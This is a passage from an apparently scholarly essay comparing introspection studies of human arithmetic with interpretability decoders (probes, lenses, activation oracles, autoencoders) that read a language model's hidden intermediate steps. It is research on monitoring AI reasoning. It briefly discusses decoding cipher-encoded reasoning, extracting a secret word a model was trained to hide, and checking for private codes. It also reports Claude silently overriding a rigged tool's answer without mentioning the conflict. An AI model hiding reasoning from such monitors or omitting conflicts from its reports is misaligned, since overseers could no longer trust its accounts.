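The counting model also fits some of the smallest problems poorly. It predicts equal times for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, since both take five steps. Across all 90 students, adding 1 and 4 took about 817 milliseconds in either order, and adding 2 and 3 took about 886, though these averages include people who said they calculated. A single count at a steady pace would also take the same extra time for each unit added to the second number, whatever the first number was. Among the 51 students who reported remembering, each unit added only 17 milliseconds when the first number was 1, but between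 53 and 60 when it was 2, 3 or 4.

Delaying the reports until after the timed trials protected those trials from reactivity, but it also meant that nobody knew which strategy a student had used on any of them. Siegler could match each time with a report of the same trial. The Geneva students had already solved each problem six times before they gave their reports, and some may have switched from counting to memory by then. A small amount of slow counting would be enough to produce the observed slope. If people counted out both numbers at a child's pace of 400 milliseconds per step on one trial in nine, the average time would rise by about 45 milliseconds per unit. Uittenhove and colleagues answer that occasional counting should also have produced a slope on the other small additions. This is a fair answer, but it again relies on the same 18 problems.

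Other tests rely on neither the reports nor the disputed slope. Practising a procedure often speeds up other problems that require the same steps, and Campbell and Chen used this effect in *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition*. In alphabet arithmetic, where people solve B + 3 by counting C, D, E, practising B + 3 makes them faster at B + 2 and B + 1. If adults solve 4 + 3 by counting, practising it should also speed up 4 + 2 and 4 + 1. Three experiments with 108 participants found no such transfer, which is evidence against fast counting. However, Baroody argues in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)* that the evidence for memory is not clear-cut either.

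*Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, a later brain-imaging study, supports the other side. It reports that the response to the size of very small additions increases with age in part of the parietal lobe, and interprets this as a sign that counting has become automatic. The usual account, in which children give up counting and come to rely on memory, would not obviously predict this increase. But the response does not directly show that someone is counting. A person who retrieves an answer may also register how large the numbers are, so both explanations remain open for now.

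### What a disagreement rules out

Unlike Siegler's recordings, response times can contradict a report only if we assume something about how long the reported process takes. The Geneva results show that two claims can't both be true: that the 51 students retrieved every answer they said they remembered, and that retrieval takes the same time whatever the size of the problem. We can't tell from these results which claim is false. Uittenhove and colleagues reject the first, and Chen and Campbell reject the second.

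A researcher faces much the same problem when a model's timing does not fit a decoded intermediate value of 21. The readout may be wrong, or the model may form 21 at a different point than the researcher assumed.

Reports that disagree with behaviour can still be useful. Over all 81 additions, the same 51 students averaged 907 milliseconds when they reported remembering and 1,407 when they reported calculating. Their reports separated quick answers from slow, deliberate ones, which is enough for many purposes, although the students may have described two different quick processes as remembering.

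Measures that are more objective than such reports also need testing, because they can still mistake one process for another. Metcalfe (2010), in *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, examined a method that requires no introspection and instead tests people's memory for the original numbers after they have answered. The idea was that a longer calculation leaves more time for the numbers to fade, so poor memory should indicate calculation. Metcalfe found that switching from arithmetic to a memory task distorted the results, and that the method missed at least one established influence on people's choice of strategy.

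In *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, Logie (2023) recommends that rival laboratories design and run experiments together, because debates between competing groups tend to perpetuate themselves. In the debate over small additions, the two sides could agree before collecting data on whether to include sums of 9 and 10 in the analysis, and on how much transfer from 4 + 3 to 4 + 2 each theory predicts. They could also collect reports on some of the timed trials and include a silent condition, as Robinson did with children.

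## How decoders produce intermediate steps, and how they can mislead

A child could tell psychologists how she had added 3 and 6, but when a language model answers without a chain of thought, its output contains no intermediate steps, so a researcher has to choose or train a decoder to look for them in the model's state. Each type of decoder performs a different calculation on that state, which affects how easily it can return 21 when the model never formed it, or miss 21 when the model did.

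### Linear probes

To build a probe for the first sum in problems like (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, a researcher runs the model on thousands of them, saves the vector h at one layer and token position, and labels each vector with the correct sum. A linear probe gives every possible sum k a score:

s(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

Here w(k) is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The dot means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding the results, and b(k) is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the correct sum usually gets the highest score. On new problems, the probe returns the highest-scoring sum, and the researcher counts how often it is right.

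Since the researcher supplies the labels, a probe trained on sums returns a sum for any vector, even one from a model reading a poem. A more serious problem is that the probe may learn the task itself. Even a linear probe can add, though linear probes are popular partly because they seem too simple to solve a problem on their own. In the earlier example, the state keeps the two inputs along separate directions, h = 4u + 17v. If training has produced the weights w(k) = k(u + v) and the constants b(k) = −k²/2, the score for k is 21k − k²/2, which is 220 for 20, 220.5 for 21 and 220 for 22. The probe therefore picks 21, and the same weights give the right sum for any other pair of whole numbers.

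### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect probes that learn too much by themselves. They studied probes that identified parts of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

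For sums of two digits, a researcher could draw a random number from 0 to 18 for each of the 100 possible pairs, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Two probes might then score as follows:

| Probe (illustrative) | Accuracy on sums | Accuracy on random numbers | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with several layers of its own | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Small and linear | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

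The large probe is more accurate, but it learned the random numbers almost as well, so its score of 0.98 is poor evidence that the state contains a sum. Merin's random functions were a control of this kind, and selectivity measured against them is at most 0.01 for the real sums and differences.

Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, first-layer probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately than second-layer probes, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

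The control works only if the same pairs appear in the training and test data. No probe can predict a random number for a pair it hasn't seen, so if the test pairs were all new, even a probe that could memorise a great deal would look selective.

High selectivity shows that a probe hasn't memorised the answers, but the probe may still have calculated them. The probe with weights k(u + v), which did all the adding itself, would do very well on the sums and badly on the random numbers, because a state that holds only two numbers gives a linear probe little room to fit 100 arbitrary outputs. Its selectivity would be high even though the model had never added anything. Addition is a simple function of the inputs and a random table is not, so failing the control is little evidence about whether the probe can add. Selectivity also doesn't show whether the model uses the sum later.

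A probe can also beat chance because some answers are more common than others. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained a small looped model on chains of invented facts with 40 possible answers, then probed it for answers it could not yet give. On questions written as English-like sentences, the probe was right 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for both guessing and an untrained copy of the model. But a baseline that relied only on how common each answer was reached 4.8 percent, so most of the probe's apparent success could have come from uneven answer frequencies. On a version of the task with symbols instead of sentences, the probe reached 10.2 percent and the same baseline 4.6 percent. Lam-Muir still does not conclude that the model used the information.

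### The logit lens

A lens needs no labels, because it uses the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens takes the step that normally turns the final vector into token scores and applies it to a vector from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

The vector h(ℓ) is the state at layer ℓ, and norm rescales it as the model does before its last step. W is the model's output matrix, with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The output is a list of tokens ranked by probability.

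The final vector equals h(ℓ) plus the updates from all the later layers, so the logit lens leaves those updates out. This works fairly well near the end of the model, where few updates remain. In earlier layers, the model may encode the same concept differently, and the lens's top tokens can be gibberish. *J-Space* (2026), an article, gives an example from a small demonstration on Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the earlier layers shown, the top tokens were words like "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. A reader of these results might conclude that the model identified the spider very late, but the lens may have failed to decode it sooner.

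The logit lens does better when the hidden word is one that the model is about to express. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. They could check the decoded words against the deciphered text. The logit lens often returned the English word that the model was about to write in cipher, most reliably around layer 58. Fang and Marks caution that their light training may have left the original English representations largely in place. Their case is also easier than decoding the 21 in our arithmetic problem, because the model never writes 21 in any form.

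### The tuned lens

The tuned lens tries to correct for the change in encoding between layers. It first passes the state through a trained matrix A(ℓ) and adds a trained constant vector c(ℓ):

tuned lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + c(ℓ)))

Researchers fit A(ℓ) and c(ℓ) separately for each layer so that the output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This objective rewards a decoder for forecasting what later layers will do with the state as much as for translating what the state contains.

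Suppose one number in the state, x, is 2 in text about a spider's legs and 0 elsewhere, and later layers add 10 to the score for "eight" whenever x is above 1. A straight line fitted to these cases has a slope of 5, so it gives a score of 10 when x is 2. A lens fitted this way will display "eight" at a layer where the model has computed "spider" but not yet "eight".

Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens does skip ahead like this. On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" in first place, instead of "Mars", from 38 percent of the way through the model onwards. In the earliest third of the model, removing c(ℓ) from the tuned lens made its output nearly identical to the logit lens's. Since c(ℓ) is the same for every input, almost none of the tuned lens's improvement over the logit lens at those layers came from the state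 it was supposed to decode.

In the arithmetic problem, a tuned lens might show 49 while the state still holds only 21 and the numbers needed to continue. A researcher could mistake this for a shortcut.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced and used for most of the readouts described so far, replaces the trained matrix with a measured one. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, the entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the j-th number of an earlier vector, for a very small change. The lens uses an average of many such tables:

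J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], with t′ ≥ t

The vector h(ℓ, t) is the state at layer ℓ and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the final state at the same position or a later one. The symbol ∂ marks a very small change. E stands for the average over all the pairs of positions and over 1,000 short passages of ordinary text. The readout is then

Jacobian lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

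If J(ℓ) changed nothing, this would be the logit lens.

The Jacobian for one passage would reflect both the model's general tendency to say a word when a concept is present and how the model uses the concept in that passage. Averaging across passages keeps mostly the general tendency. Including later positions also matters, because the model may be likely to express a concept soon but not in the next token.

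*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, explains why a slope works better here than the tuned lens's fitted line. A tiny increase in a concept is too small to trigger the steps that usually follow from it. In the spider example, raising x from 2 to 2.01 leaves the score for "eight" unchanged, so the slope is zero and the lens gets nothing for "eight" from x. But if the later layers raised the score smoothly, by 5 for each unit of x, the slope would be 5 and the Jacobian lens would display "eight" early too.

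On the same Gemma prompt, the article that demonstrated the logit lens found "spiders" in the Jacobian lens at layer 21, several layers earlier than in the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues tested the three lenses in larger models, using six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts they already knew. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably in every set. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on questions requiring several facts in sequence and larger on arithmetic with an order of operations, where the values also tended to appear in the order the calculation needs. The scoring was fairly generous. A concept counted as found if it was among the top k tokens at any layer, so with 25 layers and a k of 10, it has up to 250 places to appear. This is reasonable for comparing lenses, but someone who already expects the value 21 and searches that many places is more likely to find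 it by accident.

The lens's most obvious gap is that it can display only values that have their own token, and many models split numbers into single digits. According to the review, such a model probably still represents a number like twenty-two as one value. In our problem, the lens could then show "2" and "1" but never "21", and the "2" could equally come from the "× 2" in the question. Gurnee and colleagues offer a way to extend the lens to longer words and phrases, and they expect that this method could be improved.

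Even a readout that contains all the right tokens does not show how they are related. If 21 and 42 both appear, for example, the readout does not show whether the model doubled 21 to get 42. Readouts from the first third of the model are mostly noise, and the lens directions active at any moment account for no more than about a tenth of the variation in the state. The rest may include values that the model uses but is not set up to output as tokens.

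### Decoders that write sentences

Other decoders use a second language model to describe the state in sentences. Patchscopes inserts a vector from the model under study into the second model as it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", which the second model then completes. This needs no training if the two are copies of the same model. Latent Interpretation Tuning, or LIT, trains the second model to answer questions about the vectors from a whole layer.

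An activation oracle is a more general version of LIT. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes its input as a question plus a row of placeholder tokens, one for each vector v(i) taken from the model under study. The oracle has its own vector h(i) at each placeholder, and the method adds v(i) to it after adjusting the length:

h′(i) = h(i) + ‖h(i)‖ × v(i) / ‖v(i)‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so the added vector is always as long as the oracle's own vector. The oracle then runs normally and writes an answer. Its training includes classifying text, answering questions about hidden instructions, and predicting the tokens before or after a given vector.

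These decoders can output a sentence such as "the model has added 4 and 17 and will double the result", which no lens can. But the second model may have done the addition itself or supplied a fact from its own training.

### Testing where the sentences come from

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) compared Patchscopes and LIT with a baseline that had no access to the internal state. The comparison used six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations, on topics such as countries' currencies. With Llama 3.1 8B as both the decoder and the model being decoded, LIT scored 0.64 on average and Patchscopes 0.38. The same model also scored 0.64 when it received only the original text and the question. A decoder's success on these questions is therefore not evidence that it read anything beyond the input.

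The decoder does not normally see the original text, but it may be able to recover that text from the states. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from the states at one layer, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. On most of the question sets, the language model answered about as accurately as LIT.

To test whether the answers drew on the knowledge of the model under study or of the decoder, the researchers invented people with made-up countries, foods and games. They first taught these facts only to the model under study, and Patchscopes and LIT both scored zero on all six kinds of fact. When they instead taught the facts only to the decoder, LIT scored between 0.12 and 0.45, and Patchscopes between 0.24 and 0.50. Some of this may be luck, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers, and a Patchscopes answer counted as correct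 if it appeared in any of the outputs from different layers. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the higher scores, and the zeros in the first arrangement also suggest that it wasn't the main cause. The models were fairly small, but the experiment shows that a decoder can report a fact that the model under study has never learned.

Activation oracles have a similar weakness. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the oracles' answers were often vague, and confidently wrong when pressed for detail. Many apparent successes came from text inversion, in which the oracle recovers nearby text from the state and answers from that. Russo's students may have done something similar when they could see the addition problem while reporting their steps.

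A better test is to ask the oracle for something that isn't in the text, such as a secret word that researchers have trained a model to hide. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that an oracle named the word correctly 46.6 percent of the time. In the 19.4 percent of cases where at least eight of ten repeated answers agreed, 94.3 percent were correct. Agreement is less reassuring for facts that the oracle could supply itself, since it might answer "France" for Lyon all ten times from its own knowledge.

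Bauer and colleagues also asked an oracle and an ordinary model that had the full text to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle averaged 2.10 out of 5 when given the states at the last 50 tokens, better than the model with the text. It averaged 1.26 when given only the last state. So the states can add something to the text, but 2.10 is a low score, and the researchers warn that automated graders are noisy on open-ended answers.

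Decoders can also fail to report information that is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that stopped naming particular concepts correctly after further training. A linear probe could still find the concept inside the oracle, but the oracle failed to name it and was usually confident in a wrong word.

### Sentences that reconstruct the state

Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, don't need anyone to supply correct descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. A verbaliser V turns a state h into text, and a reconstructor R tries to recover h from that text alone. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

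L = E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/L₀, where L is the error in reconstructing the state from the text and L₀ is the error from always predicting the average state. Zero means reconstructing from the text is no more accurate than predicting the average, and one means perfect recovery. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two models could in principle develop a private code for passing information through the descriptions. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

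*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a false sentence about a model's state can still be sufficient to recover that state. If a model has stored 4 and 17 without adding them, the sentence "the model has worked out 21" would be false, but it would help the reconstructor by narrowing down the inputs to pairs that add up to 21, so training could reward it.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, separately measured the usefulness and accuracy of descriptions from four publicly released NLAs. A language model that saw only the descriptions picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96.6 percent of the time. Yet the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the descriptions' individual claims. In one case, the description correctly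 identified the subject as a performer's real name but invented several names, including Kristopher Ellis, where the text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell.

Lek and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions captured more than the general topic. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words but differ on who lent the book. The researchers compared how probable the right answer was given the matching description and given the description of a similar but different text. Early in training, the matching description made the right answer roughly two to three times as probable, and after a few hundred updates, three to eleven times. Unsupported claims increased in their training runs as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate.

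The percentages of unsupported claims may misstate how often a decoder is wrong about hidden steps, because the judge compares each claim with the source text. A model may well represent something that the text neither states nor implies, such as an unspoken suspicion, and a correct description of it would count as unsupported. The claim "the sum is 21" would also count as supported even if the model had never added the numbers. Invented names are still a good reason to distrust other details from the same decoder.

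Newer versions reduce the problem somewhat. Lek and colleagues changed the training signal and got equally useful descriptions with a smaller rise in unsupported claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims with extensions such as using several layers and positions at once. They also found that training for longer can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks.

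For now, NLAs are probably most useful for suggesting what to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, along with a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own answer. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly internal features affect an output. The graphs also indicated an early answer, with a feature for numbers ending in 91 already active while the model was reading the problem.

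### How decoders differ from verbal reports

When some of Siegler's children misdescribed how they had counted, their mistakes showed something about how well children keep track of their own strategies. A decoder's mistake, however, may have nothing to do with the model. On the Mars prompt, two lenses gave different words for the same state, so the difference came from the lenses. A probe can even hide a mistake by the model. If the model adds 4 and 17 and gets 22, a probe that learned to add from correct labels may still return 21 by adding the stored inputs itself.

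Decoders avoid the risk of reactivity that reports carry, because researchers can save the states and decode them afterwards. Researchers can also apply several decoders to the same state, or the same decoder many times.

But the researcher has far more choices than a psychologist who asks one question after each problem. She can pick the decoder, the layer, the token position, the labels and the number of top-ranked words to count, and she usually knows which value she hopes to see. If she tried combinations until 21 appeared, she would find it in some models that never computed it. Lam-Muir guarded against this by fixing the probe positions before testing. The version with symbols had two positions, each with its own threshold, and passing at the second could not make up for failing at the first.

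## Timing: does each step appear when the computation needs it?

Groen could infer that children were counting because they took longer to answer harder sums. This method doesn't work on a standard language model that answers in a single token. The model runs every layer once for each token it writes, so it uses as many layers for 2 + 2 as for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Its response time may vary with the length of the prompt or the load on the hardware, but not with the number of steps in the calculation.

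Researchers therefore need substitutes for response time. They can use the order of the layers as a measure of time, recording the first layer at which a decoder can read a value and the layers at which changing that value still changes the answer. They can also measure accuracy while varying how much computation the model has available, much as they might test people under different deadlines. To vary the computation, they can remove layers, run a looped model for more loops, or put filler tokens (meaningless text, such as dots or a count from 1 to 100) between the question and the answer.

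Layers are an uneven measure of time, because one layer may do much of the computation for a problem and the next almost none. The layer at which a step appears also depends on the decoder. "Spider" appeared several layers earlier with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens.

### What serial steps predict

Suppose a model solves (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in the textbook order. It spends a layers reading the problem, then s₁ layers on the first addition, s₂ on the doubling and s₃ on adding 7. The depth D at which each value is ready is then

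D(21) = a + s₁
D(42) = a + s₁ + s₂
D(49) = a + s₁ + s₂ + s₃

The values 21, 42 and 49 should appear in that order, and changing 21 should stop affecting the answer once the model has formed 42. The equations also predict how a delay should affect each value. If the first addition takes d extra layers, all three values should appear d layers late. If the doubling takes the extra layers instead, 42 and 49 should be late but 21 should not. A model could also compute 4 × 2 + 17 × 2 + 7 and form 21 only as a by-product. Its values could still appear in the right order by coincidence, but delaying 21 would not delay 49.

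The psychologist Saul Sternberg built a general method, called the additive-factors method, on this kind of reasoning in *The Discovery of Processing Stages* (1969). An experimenter changes a task in two ways and measures both effects on response time. If the changes slow two separate stages that run one after the other, the effects should add up. If they act on the same stage, the combined effect will usually be larger or smaller than the sum. In Sternberg's best-known task, people checked whether a digit was on a short memorised list. They took longer when the list was longer. Blurring the digit slowed practised people by about the same amount whatever the length of the list, which suggests that they first identified the digit and then searched the list.

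For a model, a researcher could make the first addition harder, the multiplication harder, or both, and record the layer at which the answer becomes readable:

| Illustrative | Easy multiplication | Hard multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Easy addition | Layer 60 | Layer 66 |
| Hard addition | Layer 64 | Layer 70 |

The hard addition takes 4 extra layers, the hard multiplication takes 6, and the two together take 10. If the model ran the two processes in parallel, the delay would depend only on the slower one, and the last cell would be 66.

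Sternberg's logic assumes that a slow stage passes on the same result as a fast one, and that the next stage can start whenever the result arrives. A transformer may violate both assumptions. A hard addition might produce an intermediate result split between 21 and 22, which would make the doubling harder too. The weights that do the doubling may also exist only in certain layers, so if 21 appears after those layers, it might not get doubled. A delay that would make a child answer late may therefore make a model answer wrongly. This makes non-additive effects weak evidence against serial steps. Additive effects aren't conclusive evidence for them either, because James McClelland showed in 1979 that they can also arise when each process starts before the previous one has finished.

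### The order of 21, 42 and 49

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to track the three values in Claude Opus 4.5 at the last token of the prompt. None of the values appeared in roughly the first third of the model. All three then rose in the rankings together until about 71 percent of the way through the model, where 21 reached first place. The value 42 reached first place about eight percentage points later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

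That order makes it less likely that the lens was reconstructing the step from a finished answer, but doesn't rule it out, since 49 was already climbing when 21 reached the top. The joint climb could mean that the steps overlap, or only that the model was about to write a number, which would lift many numbers at once.

The size of the gap is also uncertain. The researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, about four points apart, so only one sample lies between 71 and 79. The true gap could be anywhere from about 4 to 12 points. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* makes a similar point about how sharply the steps are divided, but still finds the arithmetic result particularly compelling.

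Part of the reason was a check that does not use the lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's state over many prompts in which the first sum was 21, and again over many prompts in which it was some other value v. They then added the difference at a single layer L:

h(L) → h(L) + m(v) − m(21)

Here m stands for the average state. With v = 30, a model that uses the sum should answer 67. The edit changed the answer in this way at around 71 percent of the model's depth and had no effect at earlier or later layers. The equivalent edit to 42 worked at around 79 percent, and the edit to 49 worked only in the last few layers.

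The failure of the late edits is more informative than the failure of the early ones. Once 42 has reached the top, changing 21 no longer changes the answer, as expected if the model computes the steps in sequence. The early edits come before the model has added 4 and 17, when its states presumably differ little between prompts with different sums, so the average difference contains little that could change the answer.

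When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the lens's direction for "spider" might have contained a little of "8", and the swap could then have changed the answer directly, without any step from animal to legs. If so, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should start to work at the same depth. In a separate experiment on two-hop questions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect about 17 percent earlier, at the median, than swapping the answer. The comparison covers only successful swaps, so it may over-represent questions that the model really does solve in two steps.

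The reviewer thinks this is also evidence against a subtler shortcut. A model might represent France as "Frenchness" plus "country" and Paris as "Frenchness" plus "capital city". It could then work out in parallel that the question concerns something French and asks for a capital, and add the two to get Paris. France could be decoded, and swapping it would change the answer, but France would not be a step in computing Paris. If the model took this shortcut, swapping France and swapping Paris should be about equally effective at the same layers, but in Sonnet they were not.

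When the reviewer and two collaborators repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate throughout, and the arithmetic result did not replicate. The reviewer suspects that the two-hop questions were too easy, with pairs as closely related as France and Paris, and that the arithmetic result failed to replicate because of an experimental error or the weaker model. Both explanations are plausible. But a fact that one model reaches in two steps may be a single association in another, so we can't assume that Sonnet's 17 percent result holds for other models.

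### When one value is easier to read than another

One value can appear before another because it is easier to read, even if both form at the same time. Suppose 21 and 42 start to form at the same layer and gain one unit of strength per layer. If the lens needs three units to rank 21 first but five to rank 42 first, 21 will appear two layers earlier.

Intermediate steps often differ in how easily they can be decoded. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's states align more closely with the lens's directions for countries than with those for number words. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3, a large open model, questions that require adding two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In one set of correctly answered questions, the first number was among the top two decoded numbers 80 percent of the time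 and the second only 48 percent, although the sum depends on both.

A fairer test compares a value with itself. In these problems, 42 changes places:

| Problem | First intermediate | Second intermediate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21 | 42 | 49 |
| (25 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 42 | 84 | 91 |
| (25 + 17) ÷ 2 + 7 | 42 | 21 | 28 |

If depth reflects the step, 42 should reach the top at around 79 percent in the first problem and around 71 percent in the second, but if it reflects how easy 42 is to decode, the depth should be the same in both. The third problem reverses the order of 21 and 42, so a lens that decodes 21 more easily would put them in the wrong order. The control needs many such problems, balanced for difficulty, because 25 + 17 may be harder than 4 + 17 and dividing may take longer than multiplying.

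Gurnee and colleagues ran a related test in Sonnet 4.5 by substituting the same value for two different intermediates. Replacing 42 with 63 raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The model therefore treated 63 differently depending on which intermediate it replaced. They made each swap across the whole upper half of the model, so the results show the role of the value but not the depth at which it appears.

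### Second hops that start too late

If the steps are serial and the number of layers is fixed, a slow first step should sometimes leave too few layers for the second. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this in six open models in *Hopping Too Late*. They generated 82,020 two-hop questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they discarded questions that it could still answer with part of the question removed ("The spouse of Imagine is"), because it might be answering those by a shortcut. They then compared questions that the model answered correctly with questions that it got wrong despite answering correctly about each fact separately.

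They used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which they could decode the bridge entity, at the last token of its description ("Imagine"), and the first at which they could decode the answer, at the end of the prompt. Subtracting the average for correct answers from the average for wrong ones gives the delay:

| Model | Layers in the model | Delay of the bridge entity | Delay of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
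| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 1.3 | 3.7 |

In four of the six models, both the bridge entity and the correct answer appeared later when the model answered wrongly. In the other two, neither did. This is roughly the pattern that the delay test predicts, but the averages include only the questions on which Patchscopes found the entity. When the model answered wrongly, Patchscopes found the correct answer in 33 to 65 percent of cases. The questions that the model got wrong also differ from those it got right. An obscure performer may have an obscure spouse, for example, which would delay both steps without one delay causing the other.

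Biran and colleagues therefore intervened with a method they call back-patching. They took the state at one token from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer in a second run, and let the model continue from there. The model then repeats some of its layers with part of the work already done, somewhat like a looped model. Repeating them can help because a model may store the fact about Lennon's spouse only in layers it has already passed by the time it identifies Lennon. Back-patching corrected between 32 and 66 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token.

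Those percentages come from a lenient test. Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs in which the state moves to an earlier layer. One of those moves might produce "Yoko Ono" for reasons unrelated to timing. The location of the successes is better evidence. In LLaMA 2 13B, moving the state at the first-hop token never helped when the destination was one of the upper layers, where few layers remain to finish the computation. But a change made that late is less likely to affect the answer anyway.

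The results support a serial route for many of these questions. They also show why Sternberg's method can't be applied to models unchanged. In his task, a person who identifies the digit late can still search the list, but if a model identifies Lennon only in a late layer, the remaining layers may be unable to find his spouse.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens were a possible way to give a model more time to compute without letting it write anything useful. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports early results in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and maths tests with filler than without it.

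That has changed. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, made models answer immediately, without written reasoning, after showing them either a count from 1 to 100 or the same problem ten times. The problems were generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Some of the results were:

| Model | Problem shown once | Problem shown ten times | Problem once, then a count to 100 |
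|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

The small changes for GPT-4.1 and for GPT-5.2 with filler could be noise, but the drop for Gemini 3 Pro could not be. Greenblatt found measurable gains in models as far back as Claude 3 Opus, so the ability existed for some time before anyone noticed it. On competition problems, Opus 4.5 improved from 45 to 51 percent with either method.

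Filler tokens let the model do more computations in parallel, such as retrieving two facts separately or attempting the same sum several times. Unlike looping or a written chain of thought, they don't lengthen the longest possible chain of steps. Every token passes through the same stack of layers, and a later token can use a result from an earlier one only in layers above the one where the result formed. If 21 forms in layer 50 at a filler dot, the token that produces the answer can use it from layer 51 onwards, which is no sooner than if 21 had formed in layer 50 at that token instead.

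Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 on short systems of equations that must be solved one step at a time. Adding dots as filler raised its accuracy from 31 to 61 percent. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position in order of depth, with earlier steps in lower layers. With 25 dots, the values spread out across the dots but kept the same order of depth. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a visual comparison on one task, so it doesn't establish that the model runs the same procedure with and without dots.

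When a model processes filler tokens before answering, the timing of its steps can be checked across token positions as well as layers. When DeepSeek V3 added two numerical facts, the first was most readable at the early filler dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. Each value was clearest at the same layer and token under both the Jacobian lens and the logit lens. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were still readable, but the sum was not.

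To test whether the positions mattered, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that shared one fact and differed in the other. They replaced the content that the dots in one question made available to later tokens with the corresponding content from its partner. Replacing all of it raised the partner's answer 70 places in the model's ranking of possible outputs. Replacing only the 12 positions where the differing fact was readable raised it 65 places, while replacing the other 41 positions raised it 12 places. The positions found by the readout therefore held most of what the model was using for that fact.

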